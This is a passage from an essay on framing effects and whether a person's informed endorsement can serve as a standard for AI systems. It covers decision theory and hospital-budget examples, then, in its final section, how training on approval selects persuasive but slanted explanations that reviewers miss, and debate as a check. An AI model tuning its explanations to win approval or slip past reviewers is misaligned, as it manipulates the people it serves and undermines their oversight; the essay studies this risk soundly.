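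They find only one piece of conscious reasoning in it. Savage preferred the certain prize on tickets 1 to 11 and was indifferent about the other tickets, so he inferred that he preferred C to D overall. This contradicted his initial preference for D, which then disappeared.

But Savage's preference for the certain prize was as much a gut reaction as his preference for D had been. He first compared a 90% chance of winning nothing with an 89% chance, which feels like a small difference. Restating the gambles as tickets made the difference feel large, because he was now comparing one losing ticket with none.

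Dietrich and colleagues then look for a mistake that behavioural welfare economists would recognise behind Savage's first reaction. He hadn't reasoned at all, so he hadn't reasoned badly. He did not lack self-control, and the percentages gave him every prize and its probability. He had missed a connection between two ways of looking at the choice, but noticing it only revealed the conflict. They argue that he resolved the conflict in favour of C because he approved of the table more than of the percentages. This is unsurprising, since he had built his theory of choice on tables of that kind.

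Another of Savage's examples has the same gap. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, bringing the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he reflects that he would not pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car, and concludes that he has made an error. Dietrich and colleagues point out that Savage never explains why the second comparison is the correct one. Perhaps people care too little about $93.85 when they are already spending thousands, but economists also suspect people of caring too much about small sums, for instance when they turn down favourable bets with small stakes.

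So another person could follow Savage through every step, reach the same two contradictory preferences, and give up the other one. Or she could give up the same one as Savage, who still felt drawn to it, and find that it returned when she next saw the percentages.

This is a strong objection to the claim that correction reveals a hidden true preference. It is weaker against endorsement after explanation, which doesn't require the director to have already had a view. If she sees both rows, decides that the total number of lives matters more than the department they are in, and stands by that, she has given her verdict. Dietrich and colleagues accept that Savage's idea of correcting an error is coherent and that an interview modelled on it would at least use each person's own standards.

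The defender still needs the director to reach the same verdict however someone shows her both rows, and the experiments make this doubtful. People tend to fit their second answer to the version they read first, and the final choices in the retirement experiment sometimes changed within a few weeks. Showing all the descriptions together is the best of these candidates for a question of value, because it removes the conflicts caused by overlooking something. But there are many ways to show them together, and the full set's authority doesn't make any one of those ways authoritative.

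### The presentation she would choose herself

Perhaps the presentation with special authority is the one the person would choose for herself. In everyday life, the simplest way to decide how to explain something to someone is to ask her. A patient can tell her doctor that she wants survival rates given out of 100 rather than as percentages, and the doctor has no reason to object.

But the director can't choose a presentation until someone describes the options, and the description may affect her choice. If the AI system accurately offers her one version about lives saved and another about deaths, she may ask for the one about lives saved. If it offers, just as accurately, one version that emphasizes the plan's benefits and another that emphasizes its drawbacks, she may feel that a responsible director ought to look at the drawbacks.

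The proposal is that she picks a presentation, and the verdict she reaches after it is the one that counts. Which presentation she picks may depend on how the options are described to her, so the proposal gives a unique answer only if every acceptable description leads to the same verdict. If they lead to different verdicts, someone has to select the right description. Letting her select it would mean describing the descriptions to her in some way, which raises the same question at the next level, and so on.

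The regress would do no harm if her choices agreed from some level onwards, which could happen but which nobody seems to have tested. If they never agree, a defender might look for a presentation that supports itself, meaning that the director would still choose it after reading it. But both versions could pass this test. After reading either the survivors version or the deaths version, she may think that the total is what matters and that the version she read shows it best. For this reason, Carlsmith considers self-support too easy to achieve. Anyone who could brainwash a person into wanting nothing but paperclips could probably also get them to describe the brainwashing as seeing the light.

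Another way out is to stop at some level and declare it final. Carlsmith imagines defining what is valuable for him as whatever ten copies of himself would want after thinking for a thousand years, with further copies checking every step. He then asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. A slightly better procedure might always have caught a mistake that the chosen one missed.

It is also unclear why a preference about explanations should overrule every other preference a person has. Suppose the director has always said that she wants to hear about survivors, and this leads her to approve a plan that horrifies her when she thinks about the heart ward. She might reasonably conclude that her preference about explanations was mistaken, rather than her horror at the plan.

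Carlsmith answers that at some point a person has to decide, and that in deciding she partly creates the standard instead of discovering it. He also sees merit in small steps, where she moves to a slightly better-informed position that she trusts and lets that version of herself choose the next step. Both answers can work for people. The director may simply settle on a way of looking at budgets and take responsibility for it. But an AI system that has to work out what she *would* endorse cannot consult a decision she hasn't made yet. If she has already asked for a particular kind of explanation, that is a good reason to give it to her, much as two people in a dispute have a reason to accept the ruling of an arbitrator they agreed on, even though the ruling may be wrong.

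### The presentation that best tracks the truth

When people want to know a fact, they already have a good way to choose between presentations, which is to use the one that most often leads to the right answer. For the physicians with AI advice, that meant withholding the advice until they had made a first diagnosis. Researchers can measure accuracy on cases with known diagnoses and apply the result to cases without them. Part of the director's question is also factual, namely whether moving £3 million will reduce the total number of deaths. An explanation that helps people judge forecasts correctly has an authority on this point that others lack, so premise 4 is false here.

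A *moral realist*, who believes that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, thinks the same holds for the rest of the question. On this view, one of the director's two verdicts is closer to the truth, and the best presentation is the one that leads people to moral truths most reliably. The realist may never learn which presentation that is, because nobody has a list of moral truths to check the results against. But a realist can still reject premise 4, because premise 4 is the claim that nothing selects a presentation, not just that we can't find out which one is selected.

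She can do so because she treats endorsement as *evidence*. On her view, the director's informed verdict indicates that the plan is right, as a watch indicates the time. Others treat endorsement as a *definition*. On their view, the plan is right because the director would endorse it. Sobel makes the same distinction for theories of well-being in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. As he describes them, subjectivists hold that the relevant desires make something good for a person, rather than merely track whether it is.

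David Enoch uses the watch to show what the second group gives up. In a 2005 passage quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, he observes that we have a reason to keep a watch's batteries charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a watch with flat batteries would be as correct as any other, since "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading".

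To find out whether the survivors version leads to right answers more often than the deaths version, we would need to know the right answers independently of both. If the right answer is whatever the director endorses after the best presentation, and the best presentation is the one that leads her to the right answer, each definition depends on the other. Whichever version we assume is best, her response to it counts as right, so that version counts as having led her to the right answer. This is true whether she endorses after the survivors version or rejects after the deaths version.

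Enoch's challenge also raises the question of why someone who treats endorsement as a definition should care whether the director is well informed. His rejoinder to Sobel, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, notes that philosophers who base moral facts on our responses rarely count all of our actual responses. They can answer the challenge about information. If the director approves the plan believing that no heart patient will be worse off, she has approved an imaginary plan rather than the real one. This is a good reason to correct her false beliefs, and it doesn't depend on an independent moral truth. But both versions of the explanation describe the real plan accurately, so this reason does not favour either.

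Another answer draws on an analogy with colour. Colours may depend on how things look to us, but we still treat some lights as better than others for judging them. The analogy partly carries over, since we discount what people say when they are drunk, rushed or misinformed without first settling whether moral truths exist. Daylight works as a standard for colour because it is a common reference point and doesn't often make navy look black, even though it changes between morning and evening. Explanations have no such agreed standard. Discounting what people say in bad conditions doesn't give a count of survivors more authority than a count of deaths.

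Carlsmith considers the suggestion that we should reason about values in whatever ways work best on questions whose answers we can check, and he asks what would justify this. Scientists may prefer simple theories because the truth in their field is often simple, but that is no reason to prefer simple values if there is no truth about values to find. The suggestion is stronger when applied to explanations, because most real decisions mix facts with values. If people understand risks better when they read "55 out of 1,000" than when they read "up 37.5%", the director should get the count, which may remove some of the shifts in her verdict. But where she understands the facts equally well from either version, success on factual questions gives no reason to prefer one.

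Someone who doesn't believe in independent moral truths could still judge presentations by something other than the director's verdict. The director runs the hospital on behalf of its patients, so one might prefer the explanations that lead directors to decisions that turn out well for patients, by the patients' own account. That would be a sensible way to choose a presentation, but it would mean giving up premise 1. The plan would then be right because of what it does for the patients, and the director could be wrong to reject it even after the best possible explanation.

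## What a shifting verdict shows, and how to combine verdicts

Premise 4 would fail if there were a principled way to combine the verdicts a person gives after different presentations, even if no single presentation has special authority. The sensible way to combine them depends on why her verdict changes. If the hospital director endorses the budget plan on Monday and rejects it on Tuesday because she slept badly, someone could ask her several more times and go with her usual answer. If she is torn between two principles, asking again may only show which principle comes to mind more often.

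Sleeping badly is an example of random noise. The director might also have made an error, her values might not rank the plan against the current budget at all, or she might hold two values that rank them in opposite orders.

### Noise

A verdict is noisy if it varies between occasions for reasons unrelated to the presentation, such as tiredness or a lapse of attention. Noise can't explain a large gap between two groups who read different wordings, because it would affect both groups alike. But it may explain much of the individual switching. In LeBoeuf and Shafir's study of the disease problem, about 21% of students switched in the direction the wording predicts and 7% in the reverse direction. If the 7% was noise, about 7 percentage points of the 21% probably were too, so about half of all the switching was unrelated to wording.

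Researchers can measure noise by asking the same people the same question again. Boerstler and colleagues did this for decisions about who should get a kidney transplant, with fewer than 50 people in each study. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a much larger version. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient's description covered eight features, including how many children depended on the patient, how many years of life the transplant would add and whether the patient had committed violent crimes. Each session contained 60 choices, and six of these came up twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks.

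On average, people departed from their own more common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other.

Keswani and colleagues argue that this instability is not just "random noise", because it was greater when people found a case harder, took more features into account or spent longer deciding. That inference seems too quick, because a small random disturbance changes a close decision much more often than an easy one, so noise would also produce more switching in hard cases.

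The researchers' better evidence is that people's answers drifted. They fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and a person's models differed more the further apart the sessions were. If the differences came only from independent noise in each session, neighbouring sessions should differ as much as distant ones. Some participants seemed to rely on fewer features over time, which simplified their decisions, while others just varied.

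The experiment does not separate noise from presentation effects, though. To stop people recognising the repeated cases, the researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped which patient appeared on the left, so some of the changed answers may have been responses to the new layout. Repeating half of the cases unchanged would show how often people switch answers without any change in presentation, and only switching above that rate supports premise 3.

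Noise is the least serious diagnosis for the standard, because averaging reduces it. If the director would endorse the plan on 80% of occasions, and her answers are independent of each other, at least two of three answers will be endorsements about 90% of the time. Averaging helps much less with close calls. If she would endorse the plan on 55% of occasions, the majority of three will be endorsements only 57% of the time.

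### Error

A shifting verdict involves an error if one of the director's answers rests on a false belief, an arithmetic slip or a missed connection. One can test for this by correcting the suspected mistake without arguing for either verdict. If that mistake caused the shift, her verdicts should then agree whichever version she read first, and still agree a month later. Tversky and Kahneman's result with pairs of gambles nearly meets this test, since everyone who saw the totals chose the better pair.

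Researchers often infer an error from inconsistency alone. McKenzie and colleagues explain that this is tempting because a psychologist rarely knows which option is best for a participant, but can easily check whether the participant's choices agree. If one option is always best for her, and the wording tells her nothing relevant, then choosing differently under two wordings means that she chose badly at least once. The psychologist seems to have shown that she made a bad choice without knowing which option is best.

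This reasoning fails if neither option is better for her than the other. McKenzie and colleagues think that this is often the case.

### Options that a person's values do not rank

The standard theory of rational choice assumes that preferences are *complete*, meaning that given any two options, a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, deny that rationality requires this. Someone may think a mug is worth between $5 and $10 without having an exact price at which she would stop wanting to buy it, and it is hard to see why having one would make her more rational.

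In an example from McKenzie and colleagues, someone is choosing between items scored on two attributes, and a point on the first matters to her two to three times as much as a point on the second. An item with scores (x, y) is worth wx + y, where w is the weight of the first attribute and can be anything from 2 to 3.

She should prefer (5, 5) to (4, 6), because the difference in value is

(5w + 5) − (4w + 6) = w − 1,

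which is between 1 and 2. But the difference between (5, 5) and (4, 7.5) is

(5w + 5) − (4w + 7.5) = w − 2.5,

which is negative if w is 2 and positive if w is 3. Her values do not rank these two items. If she picks (5, 5) under one description and (4, 7.5) under another, her choice depends on the presentation, but neither choice goes against her values.

The hospital director could be in the same position. Suppose she thinks a death in heart surgery is between one and three times as bad as a death from stroke, perhaps because the hospital itself exposes surgical patients to the risk. The table compares plans that each cause 15 extra heart-surgery deaths, and gives their net benefit in units of one stroke death avoided.

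| Stroke patients saved | Net benefit if a surgical death counts once | Net benefit if it counts three times | What her values imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | −1 | −31 | Reject |
| 30 | 15 | −15 | No ranking |
| 31 | 16 | −14 | No ranking |
| 46 | 31 | 1 | Endorse |

The plan in the original example saves 30. Describing it by the number of survivors could tip her towards endorsing it, while describing it by the number of deaths could tip her towards rejecting it, and neither verdict need be a mistake.

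The row for 31 patients shows how being unable to rank two options differs from ranking them equally. If she were exactly indifferent between the current budget and a plan that saves 30, saving one more patient would be enough for her to endorse the plan under any description. If her values do not rank the two options, one more patient may not be enough.

Researchers could use small improvements like this as a test. Such a test is especially needed for the disease problem, because both programmes save 200 people on average. As McKenzie and colleagues note, anyone who cares only about the average would be indifferent and could choose either programme without fault. If the sure programme saved 201 people instead, that indifference would disappear, and any remaining effect of the wording would need another explanation.

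Even if the director's preferences are incomplete, the standard does not give a unique answer, because her verdict on the plan that saves 30 depends on the presentation. But the lack of a unique answer would then be less worrying, because the AI system would not be acting against her values whichever answer it followed.

Several such choices can still do harm in combination. If the director adopts the plan after reading about survivors and reverses it a month later after reading about deaths, the hospital has paid to reorganise two departments twice and ends up with its original arrangement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that people may avoid this kind of loss by keeping later decisions consistent with an earlier arbitrary choice. So once the director has made such a choice, she has a new reason to stick with it.

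### When two values conflict

Preferences can also be incomplete because a person's values conflict. Sher and McKenzie use Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who must choose between supporting his mother and leaving to fight the Nazis. The student's duty as a son clearly favours staying and his duty as a citizen going, but he has no principle for deciding between them.

Offering a coin toss is a rough way to distinguish conflict from imprecision. Someone who can't decide between two mugs may be happy to let a coin decide. Sartre's student would probably feel that he was failing somebody whichever way it landed. The director would be more like the student if she held the two conflicting principles about total deaths and heart surgery.

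The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and argues that a rational person can have preferences that differ between descriptions even when she knows the descriptions refer to the same thing. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the Greek king who can sail to Troy only if he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. But he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

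Bermúdez calls these preferences *quasi-cyclical*. In an ordinary cycle, a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so whatever she picks, there is something else she would rather have. Agamemnon has only two options, and his preference between them reverses when the description of one changes. According to Bermúdez, Agamemnon is responding to real reasons on both sides, and some of those reasons have force only under a particular description, so that "stepping back from the frame weakens their hold". Bermúdez defends a framing effect only if the descriptions are consistent with each other and do not rest on false beliefs.

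If he is right, a neutral summary is not necessarily the best explanation. Describing the sacrifice as "option A, which involves one death" would remove the inconsistency but might also stop Agamemnon from appreciating what it means to kill his daughter.

Critics reply that Agamemnon does not really have two opposing preferences. Fisher (2022), in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, objects that Agamemnon knows both descriptions refer to the same outcome, which undermines the claim that his preferences are only about outcomes as described. Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, compares Agamemnon to someone who prefers coffee to tea, all else being equal, and who can choose tea without contradiction when the coffee is watery and overpriced. Agamemnon can likewise prefer, all else being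 equal, not to murder his daughter, and still decide to do it when he takes everything into account.

Dohrn (2024), in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, accepts that desires and reasons may depend on descriptions but denies that this makes preferences depend on them too. He reserves the word "preference" for what guides a person's deliberate choice. On this usage, if someone knows all the relevant facts and chooses one option over another carefully and voluntarily, she does not prefer the option she rejected.

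Bermúdez counts regret as evidence that the opposing preference survives the choice. Dohrn replies that someone may feel regret because her preferences have changed since, or because she still has a desire she decided not to act on. Bermúdez has suggested to Dohrn that people with quasi-cyclical preferences may not be acting in a fully conscious, deliberate and voluntary way, which Dohrn says makes it harder to call their actions rational.

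A verdict is a final judgement, so it is closer to what Dohrn means by a preference than to a desire. The critics are more persuasive on this point, but their account doesn't explain how Agamemnon should reach a final judgement from his conflicting desires. Lau holds that it is rational for Agamemnon to kill his daughter once he takes everything into account, but doesn't explain why the ships outweigh her. If Agamemnon's verdict depends on which description he thought about last, calling the conflict one of desires rather than preferences does not make the verdict any more stable.

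Sher and McKenzie acknowledge that their account is also incomplete here. The leading mathematical theories of choice assume that a person has already combined her values into one ranking, so they do not explain how to combine them.

### Values that are not settled in advance

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, thinks human values are often unsettled in this way. In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, he describes a 1950 American survey about press freedom. When the first question was whether communist journalists should be able to report freely from the United States, 36% of people agreed, and 66% then agreed that American journalists should be able to do the same in the Soviet Union. When the questions came in the opposite order, 90% supported freedom for the American journalists and 73% for the communists.

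Armstrong thinks most people were mildly committed to both press freedom and their own country, and that the first question made one of these commitments more prominent in their minds. He thinks it is a mistake to ask which answers revealed their real values.

The survey can't establish this by itself, for the same reason that the usual trolley experiment can't. People who answered the question about communists first had not yet read the one about Americans, which may have reminded the other group of fairness. Armstrong's diagnosis would be right about people whose answers still depended on the order of the questions after they had a chance to revise them.

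He concludes that, because people's values are underdefined, anyone who can control the experiences that shape them can manipulate them. He also concludes that an AI system can't avoid this problem by ignoring those experiences, because without them people's values would be too indefinite to guide it. He argues that there will be several safe ways to fill the gaps in people's values, and that choosing between them is itself a value judgement. For example, someone who asks whether people reveal their true values when drunk has to decide whether she wants her drunken wishes to count, and she will probably decide this while sober. Choosing a rule for combining verdicts is also a value judgement.

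### Unanimity

The most cautious rule counts a preference only if no presentation reverses it. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, developed this rule for economists who want to judge policies by people's choices even when those choices are inconsistent. They distinguish the options from the *ancillary conditions*, features of the situation that may affect a choice but that the economist does not consider relevant to its merits. Examples are the order of the options, the default and an arbitrary number mentioned beforehand. A person *unambiguously chooses* x over y if she never, under any of the conditions that count, chooses y when x is available.

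This rule has the advantage of never ranking options in a circle. Suppose a person unambiguously chose A over B, B over C and C over A. If she were offered all three, A would rule out B, B would rule out C, and C would rule out A. But she has to choose something, so the circle is impossible. Any finite set of options therefore contains at least one that is not unambiguously worse than any other.

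The rule also never rejects an option that the person would choose from the same set under one of the conditions that count. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this property makes finer distinctions.

Applied to verdicts, the unanimity rule approves a hospital plan only if the director would endorse it after every acceptable explanation, and rejects it only if she would reject it after every one. If different explanations can move the weight she gives to a heart-surgery death anywhere between one and three, the rule gives the same results as the last column of the table. It approves the plan that saves 46 stroke patients, rejects the one that saves 14, and leaves the other two undecided. If better explanations narrowed the range of weights, the rule would leave fewer plans undecided.

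The drawback is that it often gives no answer. In the disease problem, it would give none for at least half of the respondents. This is reasonable if their values do not rank the programmes, but not if they made an error that someone could have corrected.

The results also depend on which presentations count. Bernheim and Rangel admit that if every conceivable situation counted, people might contradict themselves so often that their choices would be almost useless as a guide. They allow the economist to exclude some situations, such as those that confuse or manipulate people, but want the reasons stated openly. Some exclusions are hard to justify. If someone plans on Monday to save money on Friday but then spends it, one economist may discount Friday's choice as a lapse of self-control. Another may discount Monday's because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them.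 Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choices alone cannot settle which one to discount.

When the director has to endorse or reject a single plan, adding another presentation can turn an agreed answer into no answer, but never into the opposite one. Removing presentations is riskier, because excluding the deaths version would produce a unanimous endorsement and excluding the survivors version would produce a unanimous rejection.

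### Learning from people who do not switch

Another approach is to look at people whose choices do not depend on the presentation. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to estimate what these people prefer even when each person has seen only one version.

In the disease problem, 72% of people chose the sure programme when they read about lives saved, and 22% did when they read about deaths. If the two groups were alike, and anyone who would choose the sure programme after reading about deaths would also choose it after reading about lives saved, then 22% of people would choose it under either frame. The 28% who gambled after reading about lives saved would also gamble after reading about deaths. The choice of the remaining 50% would depend on the frame.

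Among the consistent half, the share who prefer the sure programme is therefore

0.22 / (0.22 + 0.28) = 0.44, or 44%.

Averaging the two groups gives 47%. This is closer to half because it includes the people who follow the wording, who split evenly between the programmes when half of them see each version. Goldin and Reck point out that randomly giving voters one of two wordings in a referendum would move the total towards 50%, which could defeat a proposal that needed a two-thirds majority.

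The assumption that nobody moves against the frame may be false. If 7% of people moved against it, as in LeBoeuf and Shafir's study of students, the consistent groups would shrink to 15% and 21%, and the estimate would fall to about 42%. In general, ignoring such people pulls the estimate towards 50%, so the true figure here is at most 44%.

The method also assumes that consistent choices reveal people's preferences. That assumption would be wrong if people made the same mistake under both wordings. For instance, someone who never understood that the gamble could save everyone might choose the sure programme both times, and the method would count her as preferring it.

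The 44% describes only the consistent half. If the other half have preferences too, anywhere from none to all of them could prefer the sure programme, so the share for the whole population could be between 22% and 72%. The 44% applies to everybody only if people who follow the wording have the same mix of preferences as people who do not.

Goldin and Reck found that this assumption failed in their own data on workplace pensions. Some employees joined automatically unless they opted out, while others had to opt in. The employees whose choices depended on the default were more likely to prefer joining than those whose choices did not. Researchers can correct for such differences by comparing people with similar characteristics, such as education and income. They can also vary something that affects how easily people follow the frame but not what they want, such as by making some people memorise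 a ten-digit number before they choose.

These corrections are useful only if the people who switch have a preference among the programmes, based on their values, for the corrections to recover. Goldin and Reck accept that, if these people have no such preference, the analysis should stop with the consistent choosers.

Endorsement after explanation raises a further problem because the standard concerns what a particular person would endorse. If the hospital director's verdict depends on the wording, we can't infer her own verdict from the fact that 44% of directors with stable verdicts approve of such plans. Following the majority of those directors might be sensible, but it would replace her endorsement with other people's.

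### Majority and showing every version

A majority rule could adopt the verdict the director herself would give after most of the acceptable presentations. This would leave fewer questions open than unanimity, but the result depends on how the presentations are counted. Suppose she endorses the plan after reading the number of survivors or the percentage who survive, and rejects it after reading the number of deaths. The plan wins two to one. If someone adds the percentage who die and the number of deaths per week, and she rejects the plan after each, it loses three to two, even though neither the plan nor her values have changed.

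Majority preferences can also form a cycle when there are more than two options. If one presentation leads her to rank three budgets A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then she prefers A to B in two of the three presentations, B to C in two, and C to A in two. Majority rule works better when verdicts vary because of noise, since they are all responses to the same presentation and there is no set of versions to argue about.

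Showing her every version avoids having to count them, and it is the best remedy for error because each version may reveal something that another obscured. It also lets her see a conflict between her values and try to resolve it. But the versions have to appear in some order, which brings back the effect that Lawson and colleagues found, the influence of the first version. In Bernheim and Rangel's terms, letting a person choose among several choice situations creates a new choice situation with its own ancillary conditions.

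Four versions can appear in 24 orders. If similar people's final verdicts differed with the order, researchers could require unanimity across the orders. But they could not test every order on the director, because she can read the explanation for the first time only once.

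## When the AI chooses how to explain

If nobody chose the wording of explanations for its effect, some versions would tip hospital directors towards endorsing a plan and others would tip them against it, and over many decisions the shifts would roughly cancel out. They stop cancelling out when developers reward an AI system for getting approval, because the system will tend to learn which versions get approval and write those.

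### How selection magnifies a small effect

Someone might have a 50% chance of endorsing a plan after an average explanation. Her odds are 1 to 1, so her *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds, start at 0. Suppose each presentation of the same content moves her log-odds by a random amount, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. This effect is fairly small, since a presentation one standard deviation above the mean raises her chance from 50% to 57%.

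Now let the system pick the most effective of 100 presentations. On average, the largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best presentation adds 2.51 × 0.3 ≈ 0.75 to her log-odds. Her chance of endorsing becomes

1 / (1 + e^(−0.75)) ≈ 0.68.

With 10,000 presentations, the largest draw lies about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, and her chance becomes 76%. The table repeats the calculation for smaller and larger effects.

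| Presentations to choose from | Standard deviation 0.1 | Standard deviation 0.3 | Standard deviation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 54% | 61% | 72% |
| 100 | 56% | 68% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 76% | 91% |

Selection has the most influence on close questions. If the person had a 10% chance of endorsing the plan after an average explanation, the most persuasive of 10,000 presentations with a standard deviation of 0.3 would raise that chance to 26%, so she would probably still reject the plan.

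The calculation assumes that the shifts are independent and normally distributed, that the content and her understanding of it stay the same, and that the system predicts exactly how each presentation would affect her. No real system predicts this exactly. If its predictions had a correlation of 0.5 with the true effects, the gain in log-odds would be halved, and choosing from 100 presentations would bring her to 59% instead of 68%.

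Any 10,000 wordings of a budget plan would not be independent either, because most of them would share the same few features, but the system could still sway her. Suppose that an explanation involves nine yes-or-no choices, such as whether to count survivors or deaths and whether to start with stroke care, and that each choice moves her log-odds up or down by 0.1. Across the 512 possible versions, the standard deviation of the total shift is again 0.3. The most persuasive version adds 0.9, which brings her to 71%. The system could find that version without comparing all 512, because it could learn the effect of each choice separately.

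It is unclear whether 0.3 is realistic for a full explanation. In the meta-analysis that Kühberger reports, the gap between 63% and 41% is 0.9 in log-odds, so each wording of problems like the disease problem moved people about 0.45 from the midpoint. But many of those descriptions were incomplete and nobody had explained the choice, so the spread after a good explanation could be much smaller.

A small spread would also be hard for people to detect. An experiment needs about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 57%. A system that receives feedback on millions of conversations has far more data than that.

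### What training for approval selects

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes a fairly literal version of this selection. The researchers trained a reward model, an AI model that scores text, to predict how persuasive a chatbot's reply would be. The chatbot then produced several candidate replies at each turn of a political conversation and sent the one with the highest score. This made chatbots more persuasive but their claims less accurate. So the selection changed content as well as presentation, which one should expect whenever a reward depends only on the listener's reaction.

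People who review a system's output may not notice what it has learned. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) give several reasons for this in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper about AI agents that do safety research. Their main worry, which also applies to explanations, is that training on human feedback makes work look right to the people who judge it, so the errors that remain are mostly the kinds they are least likely to catch.

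Suppose a system is prone to 100 kinds of slanted explanation, and reviewers notice 90 of them. If training removes those 90, the explanations improve a great deal, but reviewers notice none of the 10 kinds that remain. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong then learns very little from it. Bowkis and colleagues stress that this can happen even if the system isn't trying to deceive anyone.

They also expect AI systems to make mistakes that do not resemble human ones. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. A hospital administrator checking an explanation for slant would look for the tricks that human advocates use, such as leaving out the heart patients. She would have no reason to look for a sentence rhythm that makes readers more likely to agree, if such a thing exists. The argument is mostly theoretical, and the paper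 does not measure how many errors of this kind reviewers miss.

### How much of AI persuasion is presentation

AI systems have become very persuasive, but most of their measured advantage over people seems to come from content. The best evidence is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

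The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a fourth experiment, people were asked to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to an AI system gave 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

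To find out why, the researchers held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The systems normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Under these limits, the systems' advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

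Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much they persuaded people. It was a better predictor than the number of words. The AI systems used fewer words expressing conviction than people did, so such words did not explain the systems' advantage. This fits the idea that the systems persuaded people mainly by telling them more.

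The slowdown changed length and speed as well as the number of claims, so it cannot isolate the effect of the claims. It is also unclear why more claims persuade. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a given person. People might also respond to the number of arguments rather than their content, taking a high number as a sign of a strong case, as they sometimes do with the length of an explanation.

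Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

These results are mostly evidence about bad explanations. Each persuader argued for one side and some of the claims were false, so the experiments do not support premise 3. They do raise a practical problem, because the director has no easy way to tell that an explanation is one-sided or wrong. If developers train the system on her approval, training won't reward it for telling her.

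Most of the change in people's opinions did not last. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to an AI system had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a person had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. If the director's endorsement faded the same way, it would be a poor guide to what she stably endorses, and the hospital would already have moved the money by then.

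### Whether debate corrects for presentation

One possible remedy is to let a second AI system argue against the plan. If the first reports how many patients would survive heart surgery, the second can point out that deaths would rise by 37.5%.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell described debate as amplifying the judge's strengths or weaknesses. Debaters have a reason to point out a judge's biases if she corrects them once she is told. If she instead welcomes anything that confirms her biases, debaters have a reason to reinforce them, and the debate could leave her more biased than before. They suggested that debate might work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it, but called this only an intuition and warned that the threshold might vary widely between questions.

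To overcome a framing effect, people must be able to correct for a description after hearing the opposite one. Their record on this is mixed. When McKenzie and colleagues showed participants "85% lean" and "15% fat" side by side, most of those who had rated the two differently did not change their ratings.

Debate also gives both sides a reason to select their presentations. If each side picks the best of 100 presentations and the effects are equally large, the two shifts of 0.75 in log-odds cancel out on average. They do not cancel out if one case is easier to present well. Suppose the standard deviation of the presentation effect is 0.3 for the case for the plan, a simple story about faster scans, and 0.2 for the case against it, which is about staffing ratios. The plan then gains about 0.25 in log-odds, enough to raise the chance of endorsement from 50% to 56%.

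In a 2004 study, the political scientist James Druckman tested two ordinary forms of opposition, using the disease problem and others like it. Some people read a problem in one wording and then in the opposite wording, which Druckman called a counter-frame. Others discussed the problem in small groups, either with people who had read the same wording or in groups that mixed the two. Counter-frames and mixed groups greatly weakened the framing effects, often until Druckman could not detect them. Discussion among people who had all read the same wording helped less. Encountering the other wording seems to be what matters, and talking to like-minded people does not guarantee it.

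This result is encouraging for debate, since an opponent can supply the other description. But nobody in Druckman's study was choosing words to win, and his problems were only a few lines long. In a long debate, the opponent would first have to notice which feature of the wording was producing the effect.

Recent tests with AI debaters mostly measure whether debate leads people to correct answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debates about COVID-19 claims with conversations in which a single AI adviser argued for one answer. People with mainstream views on COVID-19 switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of the debates and 22.9% of the single-adviser conversations.

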